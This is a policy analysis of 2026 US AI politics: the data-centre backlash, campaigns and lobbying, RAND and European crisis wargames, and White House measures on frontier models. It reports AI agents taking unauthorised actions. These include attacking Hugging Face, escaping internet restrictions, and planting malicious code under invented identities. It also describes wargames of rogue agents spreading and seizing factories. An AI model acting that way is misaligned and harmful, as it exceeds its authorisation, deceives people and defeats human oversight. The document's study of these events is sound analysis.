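Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026) describes an August 2026 survey that asked 1,000 American adults to explain their opposition in their own words. The answers give a rough idea of how common each motive is. Twenty-eight percent mentioned the environment, 15 percent their quality of life and 10 percent the cost of utilities. Thirteen percent expressed broad distrust of AI or the AI industry. Concern about losing control of AI can explain only part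 of that 13 percent, since people also distrust AI because of jobs, privacy or the wealth of its owners.

However, local costs may not explain all of the opposition. In August, Pew Research Center's *Key Facts About U.S. Data Centers* (2026) found that people who lived near a data centre had much the same views as people who did not. If experience of noise and higher bills were driving the opposition, we would expect people living nearby to be more hostile. Pew also found that between January and August the share of Americans who thought data centres were mostly bad for home energy costs rose from 38 to 50 percent, and the share who thought them mostly bad for local tax revenue rose from 12 to 21 percent. Most people probably had not checked how data centres affected their town's tax revenue. They may have come to dislike data centres in general and answered each question accordingly.

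Some of that dislike of data centres probably comes from dislike of AI itself. According to CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026), voters who thought AI did more harm than good opposed a local data centre, while those who thought AI would help society were more open to one. A data centre is one of the few parts of the AI industry that a town can vote on, so someone who fears superintelligence might vote against one because nothing else about AI is on the ballot. A translator who fears for her job might vote the same way, and the result wouldn't distinguish between the two fears.

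The timing suggests that fear of rogue AI was not the main cause of voters' opposition to data centres. In Wisconsin, the share of voters who thought the costs of data centres outweighed their benefits rose from 55 percent in October 2025 to 69 percent in March 2026 and 76 percent in the last poll before the election. Two-thirds of that rise came before the public knew about any of the year's break-ins. Clark (2026) reports in *Data Centers Are on the Ballot* that voters in Festus, Missouri, removed every incumbent up for re-election in April after officials backed a $6 billion data centre, and that in June more than 86 percent of voters in Monterey Park, California, supported a permanent ban on data centres.

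The candidates' results are harder to interpret. Democrats who had called for a pause on data centre construction won the governorships of Texas and Georgia, according to Free Press Journal's *How Backlash Against AI Data Centers Has Swayed The US Midterm Elections*. Slade and colleagues found that at least 47 winning candidates for Congress had supported a national moratorium, but they do not say how many supporters lost, so we cannot tell whether the position helped. Reason cites an analysis posted on X which found that Democrats who featured data centres in their advertising tended to do worse than those who did not. That is also weak evidence, because candidates may have used the issue most in difficult races. Trump was unpopular on almost every subject, so many of the winning Democrats would probably have won anyway.

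A few winners had taken positions on AI beyond data centres. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) names William Lawrence of Michigan, who centred his House campaign on a local data centre and called for a pause on AI development. Abdul El-Sayed, who won a Senate seat in the same state, wants to ban superintelligence. Their victories show that a candidate can hold such views and win in a competitive state, but not that anybody voted for them because of those views.

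Better evidence would be fairly cheap to collect. An exit poll could randomly assign voters to a question about data centres or one about AI that escapes human control. If 56 percent called data centres a major factor in their vote and only 15 percent said the same of AI escaping control, the supposed mandate on AGI would look much weaker. A conjoint experiment could describe invented candidates whose positions on data centres and superintelligence varied independently, which real candidates' positions seldom do. Researchers could also compare precincts close to a proposed site with precincts farther away in the same town. The most direct test would be a statewide referendum on rules for frontier developers that did not also involve a data centre.

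The AI Policy Institute found much less support for a ban on local data centres when people could choose standards instead. This suggests that many supporters of a ban are not trying to stop AGI by denying it computing power, since people with that aim would have little reason to settle for a quieter data centre. Opponents without that aim may be satisfied if a developer pays for its own electricity.

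Local limits on data centres could still slow AI development unintentionally, since frontier developers need very large ones. But a company that cannot build in Sunbury, Ohio, can try another town or country, so the limits may mainly move the computing power and make it more expensive.

### Campaigns against superintelligence

Campaigners who want to stop AGI have mostly relied on open letters and protests. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is both broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and strong public support. The signatories included the AI scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, Donald Trump's former chief strategist Steve Bannon, and Barack Obama's former national security adviser Susan Rice. This range of signatories makes the idea harder to dismiss as partisan.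 But signing required little of them, and the statement does not specify who would decide that scientists had reached a consensus. Public support would also be hard to judge, because the measured support for AI policies depends so much on how pollsters word their questions.

Another open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", followed in July 2026. Pacing means limiting how fast AI capabilities grow, a milder aim than prohibition. Two months later, the head of Anthropic published an essay with almost the same title.

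Protest groups such as PauseAI, which began in 2023, have demonstrated outside AI companies' offices. The campaign against data centres held a nationwide protest on 18 July 2026, according to Common Dreams. OpenAI found two days later that its own agents had likely attacked Hugging Face, so the protest cannot have been a response to that.

In December a new group called Irreplaceable launched a campaign to halt all frontier AI development, with a budget of at least $1 million, AP reports. Its model is the nuclear freeze movement of the 1980s, which asked the United States and the Soviet Union to stop making and deploying nuclear weapons. Voters in most of the states that held referendums on a freeze in 1982 supported it, and the House passed a resolution for one in 1983, but the two governments never adopted it. The freeze was also a simpler demand than a halt to AI development, because people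 could count missiles.

Both kinds of campaign attract people from different parties. A Republican and a left-leaning independent founded Conserve Ohio, which helped put bans on large data centres on the ballot in ten towns. In Congress, two Democrats and a Republican lead a new AI Safety and Innovation Caucus with more than two dozen members, according to Lau and colleagues. The caucus plans to investigate AI malfunctions and advise Congress on how to respond. A group like this could make a warning incident more likely to lead to legislation, because its members would already have worked on proposals.

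Other campaigners are working within one party. Alex Bores, a New York legislator who sponsored the state's law on frontier AI, co-founded Who Decides to build a Democratic coalition around AI safety before the 2028 presidential primaries. Clark reports that the group had raised $10 million by election day and hoped to raise another $20 million. Its work may win promises from Democratic candidates, but it could also make AI safety look like a Democratic cause to Republicans whose votes a law would need.

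### The money

In Oregon, a small city near Toledo, Ohio, opponents of a limit on data centres had raised $335,000 by late October, according to Clark. Vantage Data Centers gave $250,000 and four unions gave the rest. Supporters of the limit, who had raised $4,600, won with 61 percent of the vote. The campaign group Data Center Resistance estimates that the industry and its allies outspent local campaigns nationally by about 100 to 1, according to Mother Jones' *Midterm rout for data centers* (2026).

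Mancur Olson argued that small groups with a lot at stake will defeat the general public. The victories over data centres are consistent with this, because the costs of a data centre fall mainly on one community, whose residents also have a lot at stake and already know each other. In Wilmington, opponents needed only 1,122 valid signatures to force a vote. The danger from AGI is spread over everyone, so no town has a special reason to organise against it. Olson's argument still applies to a national licensing law, and victories over data centres give little reason to expect the public to win that fight.

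National groups raised much larger sums. Leading the Future is a super PAC, a committee that can spend unlimited amounts on elections if it does not coordinate with candidates. It opposes what it regards as a patchwork of restrictive state AI laws. It started in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments from backers including the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. In February 2026, the AI company Anthropic announced that it would give $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour AI safeguards.

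Super PACs that favoured faster AI development struggled to turn their money into victories (Chow, 2026, *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*). Scott Wiener, who wrote several of California's AI laws as a state legislator, won a seat in the House. Elon Musk, who owns the AI developer xAI, was the largest individual donor. He spent $474 million on Republicans, conservative groups and candidates who favoured AI, according to Mother Jones. About $224 million of his money went to Texas, where both of his preferred candidates lost.

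Not all of Musk's spending can be counted as AI money, because campaign finance records list donors and recipients but not motives, and Musk also has interests in cars, rockets and Republican politics. The losses don't prove that the money had no effect, since the candidates might have lost by more without it. Many politicians who won may also hesitate to provoke a super PAC into spending millions against them next time.

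Campaigns spent about $173 million on election advertising about data centres, almost all of it negative, according to the tracking firm AdImpact, which Clark cites. About $95 million of this went to Ohio, Michigan, Wisconsin and Pennsylvania. The industry may have outspent its opponents in small towns, but candidates in larger races evidently thought data centres were a useful subject for attacks.

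### What the companies asked for

Some frontier AI companies now say they want the government to regulate them. On 9 September OpenAI called for mandatory national rules, as Reuters reported in *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules*. Three days later Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*. The essay proposed that developers accept embedded evaluators, outside testers who work inside a company with continuing access to its models. It also called for companies to coordinate the pace of progress and for countries to cooperate. Anthropic committed to accepting embedded evaluators without waiting for other companies. Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same, and Elon Musk posted that "Dario is right", according to ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development*.

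Some of these steps require much more of a company than others. A developer can admit evaluators on its own, and this won't necessarily delay its models. A coordinated slowdown requires other developers to agree, and an agreement between competitors to hold back products could break antitrust law unless the government approved it. OpenAI's request is also ambiguous, because a national law could add to state laws or override them with something weaker.

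Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, implied in September that the industry did not need to slow down together, because each company could judge for itself when to wait. He pointed out that Meta had delayed its own Muse model over safety and security concerns (ETV Bharat, *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns*).

Nvidia, which makes most of the advanced chips used for AI, has lobbied mainly to sell more of them. Lau and colleagues report that the Trump administration agreed in December 2025 to let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to approved Chinese customers, after months of lobbying by its chief executive, Jensen Huang. Huang achieved this through his access to the president. A slowdown in AI development would hurt Nvidia more directly than it would hurt developers, who could keep selling their existing models while Nvidia lost orders for new chips.

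The industry is therefore split, as the makers of CFCs were in the late 1980s. OpenAI and Anthropic may be nearing the position DuPont was in when it accepted a ban, since a shared slowdown would reduce the danger while leaving them ahead. But unlike DuPont, they have no substitute to sell, so they could withdraw their support if the rules became strict enough to stop them from building AGI.

### Self-interest and self-restraint

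Critics see reasons to distrust the companies' warnings. A leading developer benefits if its rivals have to slow down, and warning that its product might end civilisation also suggests to investors that the product is powerful. A company that asks for regulation may also hope to write the rules itself. Politicians who distrust the industry can point out that the accord Altman and Amodei signed with Trump in September was voluntary. AP notes that it is unclear how much oversight the companies would accept in practice.

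The companies can reply that they have restrained themselves even when it delayed their work. In August OpenAI began a two-week pause in the training it uses to prepare its latest models for release, and it kept its largest planned training run of that kind on hold until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra*. Anthropic stopped outside tests of its models' hacking abilities and paused some riskier training for several weeks, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. After an agent got past internet restrictions on 20 September, OpenAI announced a broader pause covering its most capable models. It then shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests, Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*.

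Giving up a planned release is more convincing evidence of a company's concern than an essay, and hard to explain as a publicity stunt, because the company loses revenue and lets competitors catch up. But a company also has ordinary commercial reasons to hold back a product that might attack its customers. These pauses came after the companies' own systems failed, and each company decided for itself when it had done enough to resume.

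Promises made in advance have been less durable. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, and said it would now pause only if it had a significant lead over its competitors, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. This fits the game of two racing countries, and a company can act this way even if it sincerely fears the outcome.

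Even if the charge of self-interest is partly true, it is not a good argument against regulation. Sincere companies need a law to hold their rivals to the same standard, and the public needs one even more if the companies are insincere. Legislators can learn more from how a company responds to a specific bill that would cost it money than from its statements about the future of humanity. They can ask whether its lobbyists support independent audits with penalties, whether it would accept a regulator's decision to delay a model, and which candidates its executives fund.

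## What crisis exercises suggest

No government has yet had to deal with an AI system that people could not stop, so elections and lobbying cannot show how officials would respond. Researchers have instead asked current and former officials to act out such a crisis. RAND, an American research organisation that often advises the government on defence, has run hundreds of simulations about advanced AI, according to its *Center for the Geopolitics of AGI*.

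### How an exercise works

In a policy exercise, also called a wargame or tabletop exercise, participants take on roles such as defence secretary or head of an AI company. The organisers describe a crisis, the participants decide what to do, and the organisers describe what happens next. Each round is called a move or turn. An umpire or facilitator leads the discussion and, in some games, rules on the results of the participants' choices. Afterwards the participants review their decisions. The Conversation's *How wargaming can help us prepare for modern crises* (2025) compares the method to a fire drill, because it can reveal gaps in a plan before a real emergency does.

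In the game Intelligence Rising, rival teams play governments, such as those of the United States and China, and companies such as OpenAI. There are usually four teams, and a game takes four to five hours, according to Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025). Each team has to respond to what the others do.

RAND's "Day After AGI" exercises are shorter and simpler. Ten to 16 people play on the same side for two hours, often as the US president's senior security advisers. The organisers write both turns in advance, so participants' decisions in the first cannot change the second. This makes it easier to compare groups, but it also means the exercise cannot test whether a response would work.

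### The Robot Insurgency scenario

*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of one RAND scenario, each with different people. The runs began in spring 2025. Of the 50 participants, 17 were current or former government officials, including seven from the most senior ranks, and the other 33 were analysts from RAND and elsewhere. One group had only officials, while nine of the 12 people in another were junior analysts.

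The participants played members of the Principals Committee, the cabinet-level group that advises the president on national security. In the first turn, they learned that a cyberattack had hit self-driving cars, drones, robots, and water and power systems across the United States. Twenty-six people had died in Los Angeles. Other countries reported similar attacks, and American intelligence agencies could not tell who was responsible.

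Every group discussed who had done it, because the best response depended on the answer:

| Suspected attacker | Response participants favoured |
|---|---|
| China | Treat the attack as an act of war and move first to prevent Chinese action elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait |
| Terrorists | Build a broad international coalition, preferably with China in it |
| A rogue AI agent | Work with China at once to lock down networks and stop the agent spreading |

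The United States could hardly mobilise against China around Taiwan while asking for its help with computer security. If officials blamed China for something an AI agent had done, they might start a war with the country whose help they most needed, but waiting to be sure would give the agent more time to spread.

Participants therefore looked for measures that would help no matter who was responsible for the attack. They suggested protecting critical infrastructure and military communications, isolating data centres that the attacker might have compromised, and preparing to disable dangerous robots and vehicles. But they also worried that more attacks might follow, and this uncertainty made them favour more aggressive and disruptive steps.

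Participants most wanted the power to switch systems off. Every group tried to shut down systems that the attacker might have infected, but doubted that the government could do it. They did not know which systems were most vulnerable, so they fell back on the Department of Homeland Security's general list of critical sectors. Private companies own and run many of the machines, some of which come from abroad. Some participants proposed building physical off switches into machines, since an attacker could disable a switch that relied on software. Two groups discussed the risks that such switches would pose to security and civil rights. Participants also wanted to know how much a shutdown would itself harm the economy and society, but nobody could tell them.

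In the second turn, set a week later, participants learned that AI agents under nobody's control had carried out the attack. The agents had spread through computer systems around the world and were taking over factories. They had not communicated with anyone, and their motives were unknown.

Every group considered international cooperation vital, including with China, and wanted the American and Chinese governments to have set up a private channel before the crisis. But participants also feared that China or another state would take advantage of American weakness, so they asked for ways to deter that.

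Every group wanted to attack the agents, but nobody was sure how. Their ideas ranged from cutting off a single data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons, which disable electronics. One group realised that the agents had probably compromised the telephone and internet networks that officials would need to coordinate any response.

Participants disagreed most clearly about what to tell the public. Neither of the two groups that discussed it at length reached a consensus on what citizens should do. Some participants thought people might have to destroy dangerous machines themselves. Others feared vigilantes would wreck equipment needed for the recovery.

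In every group, at least some participants argued that the country would need AI to defend against attacks by AI, and they wanted a plan to keep developing it during the crisis. This complicates the prediction that a disaster would lead to strict limits, because a shock can create public demand for restrictions while also giving security officials a reason to build more capable systems.

Smith and colleagues conclude that the government needs to be able to analyse AI models quickly, make infrastructure more resilient and write a response plan before a crisis. They also expect American policy on AGI to develop mainly through crises. This is plausible and fits the theory of focusing events, but the assumption was built into the exercises. Participants joined the story after people had already died, so they could not show whether they would have acted earlier.

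### Cabinet crises in Europe

*Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes exercises with senior officials in Germany, the Netherlands and France. Each country held one session, in which 15 to 20 officials played cabinet members. In the scenario, criminals were using FlowGPT, a fictional frontier model, for large-scale cyberattacks. The government had publicly backed and funded FlowGPT's developer.

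The danger here was misuse, but the officials also struggled to establish what they were dealing with. They spent time debating whether the attacks amounted to a national crisis, because nobody had agreed beforehand on what would count as one. They could not reliably test the model themselves, so they depended on the risk assessment of a company with an interest in playing down the danger. Acting against that company meant admitting that the government had failed to oversee it and damaging a business that ministers had treated as a national asset.

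In the second turn, a competitor released an equally capable model with few safeguards and open weights, so anyone could download and run it. The government lost most of its leverage, since it could threaten to stop funding FlowGPT's developer but could not recall copies of the new model from criminals' computers. Participants also had to decide whether to share intelligence only with close allies or also with potential adversaries, and they found international negotiations too slow for the crisis.

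Shamir and colleagues recommend agreeing in advance on what turns an AI incident into a national crisis. A legal definition of loss of control would not be enough. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) defines it as a failure of human oversight to adequately constrain an autonomous, general-purpose AI, with unintended and potentially catastrophic consequences. Officials could argue for days about whether the constraint was "adequate" or the consequences "potentially catastrophic". A trigger such as "AI agents are active on the networks of three power companies" would be cruder but quicker to apply.

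### The temptation to race

Participants in several exercises found it hard to put safety first when they thought a rival might get ahead. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports that participants who thought AGI would give a decisive advantage to whoever built it first wanted a more aggressive response, which would have required the US government to bypass its usual procedures. This finding fits the two-country race game. It also suggests that a president's definition of AGI could affect policy, since some definitions make a decisive advantage sound much more likely than others do.

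The same conflict arose in exercises about economic crises. RAND's *Infinite Potential—Insights on Economic and Societal Impacts Across Two Scenarios* covers 26 games held between April 2025 and May 2026. Players feared that adopting AI faster to keep pace with China would worsen unrest at home and that slowing down could mean losing economic and political ground abroad, and they found no good way to avoid both.

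Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2025) draw on 43 games of Intelligence Rising over four years in *Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics*. They find that races between the teams were destabilising, and that players reached international agreements but had difficulty making them robust. This is somewhat more hopeful than the simplest race model, because the players could negotiate. However, the findings rest on the experience of the games' facilitators, who may remember a dramatic collapse better than an agreement that held.

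### Slow attribution, and what happened in 2026

Attribution was also a problem in games without a rogue AI. RAND's *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Societal Warfare Games* describes seven games, held between June 2025 and April 2026, in which China spread propaganda that exploited Americans' anger about AI and lost jobs. The campaign escalated to physical attacks on AI infrastructure, and players could not tell protest, foreign influence and sabotage apart in time to respond. State and local officials could face the attacks first, without clear communication with federal agencies.

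RAND concludes that governments should treat public trust in AI as a matter of national security. One risk of this advice is that officials who have just taken part in an exercise about a Chinese influence campaign may be too quick to blame foreign influence when Americans vote against data centres. Americans who voted this way mostly had ordinary local reasons.

The incidents of 2026 are a limited test of whether attribution is as slow as the exercises suggest. OpenAI traced the Hugging Face attack to its own agents four days after the victim disclosed it. That the finding came from the company running the agents supports the European officials' worry about relying on developers for information.

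The UK government's AI Security Institute moved much faster when its own tests went wrong. Agents it was testing took unauthorised actions on the internet in 10 of 122 runs, according to *How We Will Know We Have Lost Control Of AI*, an opinion piece in Eurasia Review. One agent tried to slip malicious code into a public software project and invented identities to get it approved, but a human maintainer refused. After the institute detected unusual data transfers on 28 July, it stopped the runs and isolated the machines within an hour.

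The institute did not have to work out whose agents they were or ask a company to turn anything off. This suggests that the delay depends more on who has the records and controls the machines than on how quickly officials think. A regulator could shorten the delay by requiring developers to log what their agents do and hand over the logs in an emergency. But these were easy cases. In Robot Insurgency, nobody had claimed the agents, and a developer expecting criminal charges might not volunteer the information within four days, or at all.

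### Who has a plan?

Other governments have rehearsed AI crises. Canada's Privy Council Office, which supports the prime minister and cabinet, held a one-day exercise in March 2025 with the Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a think tank. About 30 people took part, including security and intelligence officials. CIGI's *AI National Security Scenarios* recommends that governments immediately start to assess and address the most difficult scenarios.

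Executives at Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI developers have been working through how the public and politicians would react to an AI catastrophe, according to Ya Libnan's *AI companies plot “the day after”* (2026). They think the most likely cause is a cyberattack that cuts off banking, the internet, or even power and water. They assume that Democrats would quickly try to shut down AI development but would face serious obstacles, partly because the economy depends on AI investment and people have already downloaded models that can cause harm. OpenAI confirmed that it runs preparedness exercises but said it does not treat the scenarios as inevitable, according to Tom's Hardware's *Top AI labs reportedly planning for catastrophic AI event fallout*.

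The executives did not expect Congress to pass regulation in October 2026, but they wanted to influence the laws it would turn to after a disaster. If Kingdon is right that governments in a crisis favour proposals somebody has already worked out, this strategy makes sense for the companies and should concern everyone else. Officials in RAND's exercises repeatedly found they had no plan. In a real emergency, they might adopt the companies' plan because it was the only one available.

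### How much the exercises can tell us

The exercises are more useful for finding missing capabilities than for predicting decisions. Anyone can check whether the US government has a list of vulnerable machines or a secure line to Beijing, and the answer does not depend on how well someone played the secretary of state. But the players' decisions may not match those a president would make while thousands of people were dying.

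The participants were also unrepresentative of government. RAND invited people partly because they worked on AI policy or had shown an interest in it, so they may take the danger more seriously than the officials who would be in charge. RAND's *Infinite Potential—Insights On Artificial Intelligence Loss of Control Across Five Scenarios* draws on 26 games, but the number of games does not remove this problem because RAND designed all of them.

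What participants ask for depends heavily on the scenario. Those who faced a cyberattack wanted better cyberdefence. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) reports on ten exercises about an AI-generated virus, in which the 119 participants' proposals included better biological surveillance. A finance ministry could not use either result to decide which to pay for first. The organisers of Robot Insurgency emphasised loss of control because of the possible scale of the harm. RAND's donors for that work included Jaan Tallinn and Open Philanthropy, who also fund efforts to reduce catastrophic risks from AI. RAND says that donors have no influence over its findings. Even so, a scenario that begins with a successful AI attack cannot be evidence that such an attack is likely.

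How organisers describe a government's character at the start of a game can also decide the outcome. In one tabletop game by AI Futures, the US government was competent and very worried about AI, and it led an international pause that kept people in control. In another game, China had that role and the AIs won. One game of each kind is little evidence about either country.

Participants in an exercise don't face real consequences, such as losing an election, a job or a relative. In a RAND Europe game about regulating AI in healthcare, players typically agreed within minutes, The Conversation reports, whereas real ministers would have faced lobbyists, budgets and angry patients. The lack of consequences may also make participants too willing to shut down a power grid or threaten a war.

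RAND plans to repeat Robot Insurgency with changes such as letting participants find out quickly who carried out the attack. It could learn more by choosing at random which groups get that information. If the informed groups were much less inclined to threaten China, that would be good evidence that faster attribution could prevent a dangerous mistake. If they made the same choices as the others, governments might do better to spend money on backup systems rather than on faster attribution.

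## What governments have done without passing laws

Officials in crisis exercises repeatedly found that they lacked both the powers and the plans they needed. The US government faced a milder version of that problem in 2026. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that Trump opposes a federal AI law and Congress is at an impasse. The executive branch instead used orders, export controls, private requests and a voluntary accord. Of its main steps, only the export controls and an inquiry by the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection and competition law, could force a company to do anything.

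| Date (2026) | Step | What prompted it | Could it force a company to act? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 June | Executive Order 14409 | The hacking ability of Anthropic's Mythos model | No |
| 12 June | Export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models | Security fears | Yes |
| 26 June | Request that OpenAI limit its launch of GPT-5.6 | Talks about the model's capabilities | No |
| 29 September | White House Accord on Super Intelligence | Break-ins by AI agents and calls for a slower pace | No |
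| 30 September | FTC official confirms an inquiry into AI developers | Concerns about AI safety | Yes |
| 4 October | Super Intelligence Force | Growing calls for safeguards | No |
| 3 December | Deadlines for the accord | Putting the accord into practice | No |

### The June order

In April, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview found thousands of previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers, according to *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models* (Tom's Hardware). An early draft of an executive order would have made government vetting of such models mandatory. *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026) reports that in late May the administration postponed a draft nearly identical to the final order, even though it had already invited AI executives to the White House. The order Trump signed on 2 June gave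 the government up to 30 days with a model before wider release, down from 90 in earlier drafts. Mondaq describes the 30-day limit as a compromise between officials worried about national security and officials opposed to regulation.

The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) sets out the process. The National Security Agency (NSA) and other agencies develop a classified test of how well AI models can hack, and choose the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". A developer may ask whether a model it is building qualifies, and the NSA's director decides. If it qualifies, the developer may let the government examine it for up to 30 days before anyone else outside the company gets it. The developer and the government also choose "trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure, who receive the model early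 so that they can repair their systems before criminals have a similar tool. Because the partners receive the model only after those 30 days, the public may wait considerably longer than that.

Trump's order binds federal agencies but not developers. It also bars the use of its section on frontier models to create mandatory licensing, which would require government approval before anyone trains or releases a model. Just Security argues that this conceded little, because the president could not lawfully have created such a system without a statute authorizing it, and the courts would have stopped him. The order also gives nobody a right to sue under it, so a hospital that officials left off the list of trusted partners could not use it to challenge their decision.

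Even if every developer took part, the order would cover only some of the ways people could lose control of AI. The classified test measures hacking ability, so a model that was good at deceiving its overseers but mediocre at hacking could fall below the threshold. The review also takes place shortly before release, so it does little about harm that a model causes while its developer is still testing it. The agents that attacked Hugging Face, for example, were taking part in a company's own test.

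The order gave the leading role to the NSA, an intelligence agency, rather than to CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing body. CAISI had already signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024, when it was called the US AI Safety Institute, for access to major new models before and after release. These agreements are voluntary too, but they have led to security fixes. OpenAI reported in *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI systems* (2025) that CAISI found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, which operates a computer for its user. By combining the flaws with a way of misleading the model, testers could take over a user's session about half the time. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day. Outsiders will find it harder to judge the NSA's tests, because the benchmark is classified.

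### When a request is hard to refuse

On 12 June, ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. The Brennan Center (2026) describes this as a ban on foreigners using Claude Fable 5, the public version of Claude Mythos 5. Americans lost access too, presumably because Anthropic could not quickly tell which users were foreign. Export controls rest on existing law, so the department did not need the June order to impose them.

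Two weeks later, OpenAI gave GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. It had planned to release the model to everyone. Sam Altman called the change "bad news" and said the government had requested it. On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad launch. *The US now has a de facto model licensing system* (Lee, 2026) concludes from the OpenAI case that the government was adopting a policy for the whole industry rather than singling out Anthropic.

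Adam Conner, a technology policy specialist at the left-leaning Center for American Progress, still used the phrase "de facto licensing" in October in *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026), published on the legal site Lawfare. He makes the argument at length in the Center's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. Officials now decide what standard a model must meet, who may have it early and when the public may use it, which are the main decisions a licensing agency makes. They do not need a legal power to block each release, because every developer saw what happened to Anthropic. A writer at FAI, a right-leaning think tank, reached the same conclusion in *What Should Be Done* (2026) and had predicted this outcome when Trump signed the order.

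The description fits June and July well, but two cases are not many. Conner also accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same. The clearest test would be for a company to release a covered model against the government's wishes. If officials did nothing, the framework would be voluntary in practice as well as in name. Companies have little reason to try this, especially if they want government contracts.

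The arrangement is worse than a licence in one respect, because the public cannot read its rules. A company that applies for a licence can usually read the criteria, expect a decision by a certain date and appeal if officials refuse. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reports that leading developers met officials at the White House in early August to discuss the framework. The administration reportedly completed it that week but did not publish it. In September a coalition asked for its release, arguing that Congress needed to see it while writing its own rules (ARI, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026). By mid-October the public still did not know which models the framework covered, who had access to the document, or whether developers could also share their models with foreign governments.

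Some of this secrecy is reasonable, because a published hacking test could help attackers, and developers could train their models to score just below a published threshold. But neither reason applies to the procedure, the deadlines or the qualifications of a trusted partner. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) points out that the NSA's director both helps set the threshold and decides which models cross it, with no outside expert to catch a mistake. It proposes that government-funded research centres, which take no money from AI developers, check the assessments, and that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), CAISI's parent body, publish criteria for trusted partners. This would take more time and money, but the centres already have secure facilities and suitable staff.

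Secrecy also makes it impossible to rule out favouritism. Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, warned in June that officials could use the choice of partners to punish companies in conflict with the administration. The Defense Department had already labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk, which bars defence contractors from using its technology, and Anthropic had sued. The export controls on Anthropic's models may have been imposed purely for security, but nobody outside the government can check without published criteria. Conner gives a more extreme example, in which officials secretly give the Republican National Committee early access to a powerful model before an election and refuse it to the Democrats.

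### The accord

On 29 September, Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Unlike the June arrangement, it is public, and a company that ignores it faces no consequences. It is one page long, according to ABP Live's *Trump’s ‘Super Intelligence’ AI Accord*, and the companies are Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI, which is now part of SpaceX. Microsoft, which also develops frontier models, did not sign.

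The accord's name reflects a change in federal terminology. On the same day, Trump ordered federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence" wherever the law allows, and asked for a proposed federal definition within 60 days, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. The accord therefore concerns today's frontier models, and signing it did not commit anyone to a position on superintelligence in the usual sense.

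Each company promised four layers of checks:

- controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, and stop it from hacking or entering technical systems in unintended ways;
- an internal team that makes sure those controls work;
- an independent external auditor or evaluator that assesses them as well;
- an independent committee of the board of directors that receives the reports and sees that the company fixes any problems.

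This addresses the danger of losing control more directly than the June order does. It covers alignment as well as hacking ability, and it applies during training, when several of the year's incidents would have been easiest to prevent. According to the text, which The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* quotes at length, it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" later. But Trump and the companies announced no means of enforcing the accord, which Trump called "morally binding".

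The external audit is the most important promise because only it involves somebody outside the company. The accord includes neither a government-appointed auditor nor a common method of testing. In Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), an auditor argues that the accord needs rules for auditors, partly so that careless ones do not undercut careful ones. If one firm asks for three months and full access to a model's training records, and another offers to spend two weeks reading the company's own safety documents, the company can hire either and say it has kept its promise. It has a reason to choose the second firm, which is cheaper and less likely to find anything embarrassing.

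### The Force and its deadlines

On 4 October Trump put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of a new Super Intelligence Force. The other members are FTC chair Andrew Ferguson and senior officials from the Pentagon and the government's personnel office, according to AP's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). The group reports to Trump and his chief of staff. Its main job so far is to coordinate and advise. Trump did not say what powers it would have, according to The News International's *Trump's Super Intelligence Force*.

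Gold (2026) reports in *White House's AI task force gets to work* that the Force adopted its charter on 15 October and has 120 days to answer questions about how the government should handle AI. If the period runs from that day, it ends on 12 February 2027. The Force also asked the president's council of science advisers to report on three kinds of risk: cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity and "dual-use" applications (those with both civilian and military uses), and "model control and accountability". The request about model control is the closest the administration has come to asking its scientists about loss of control.

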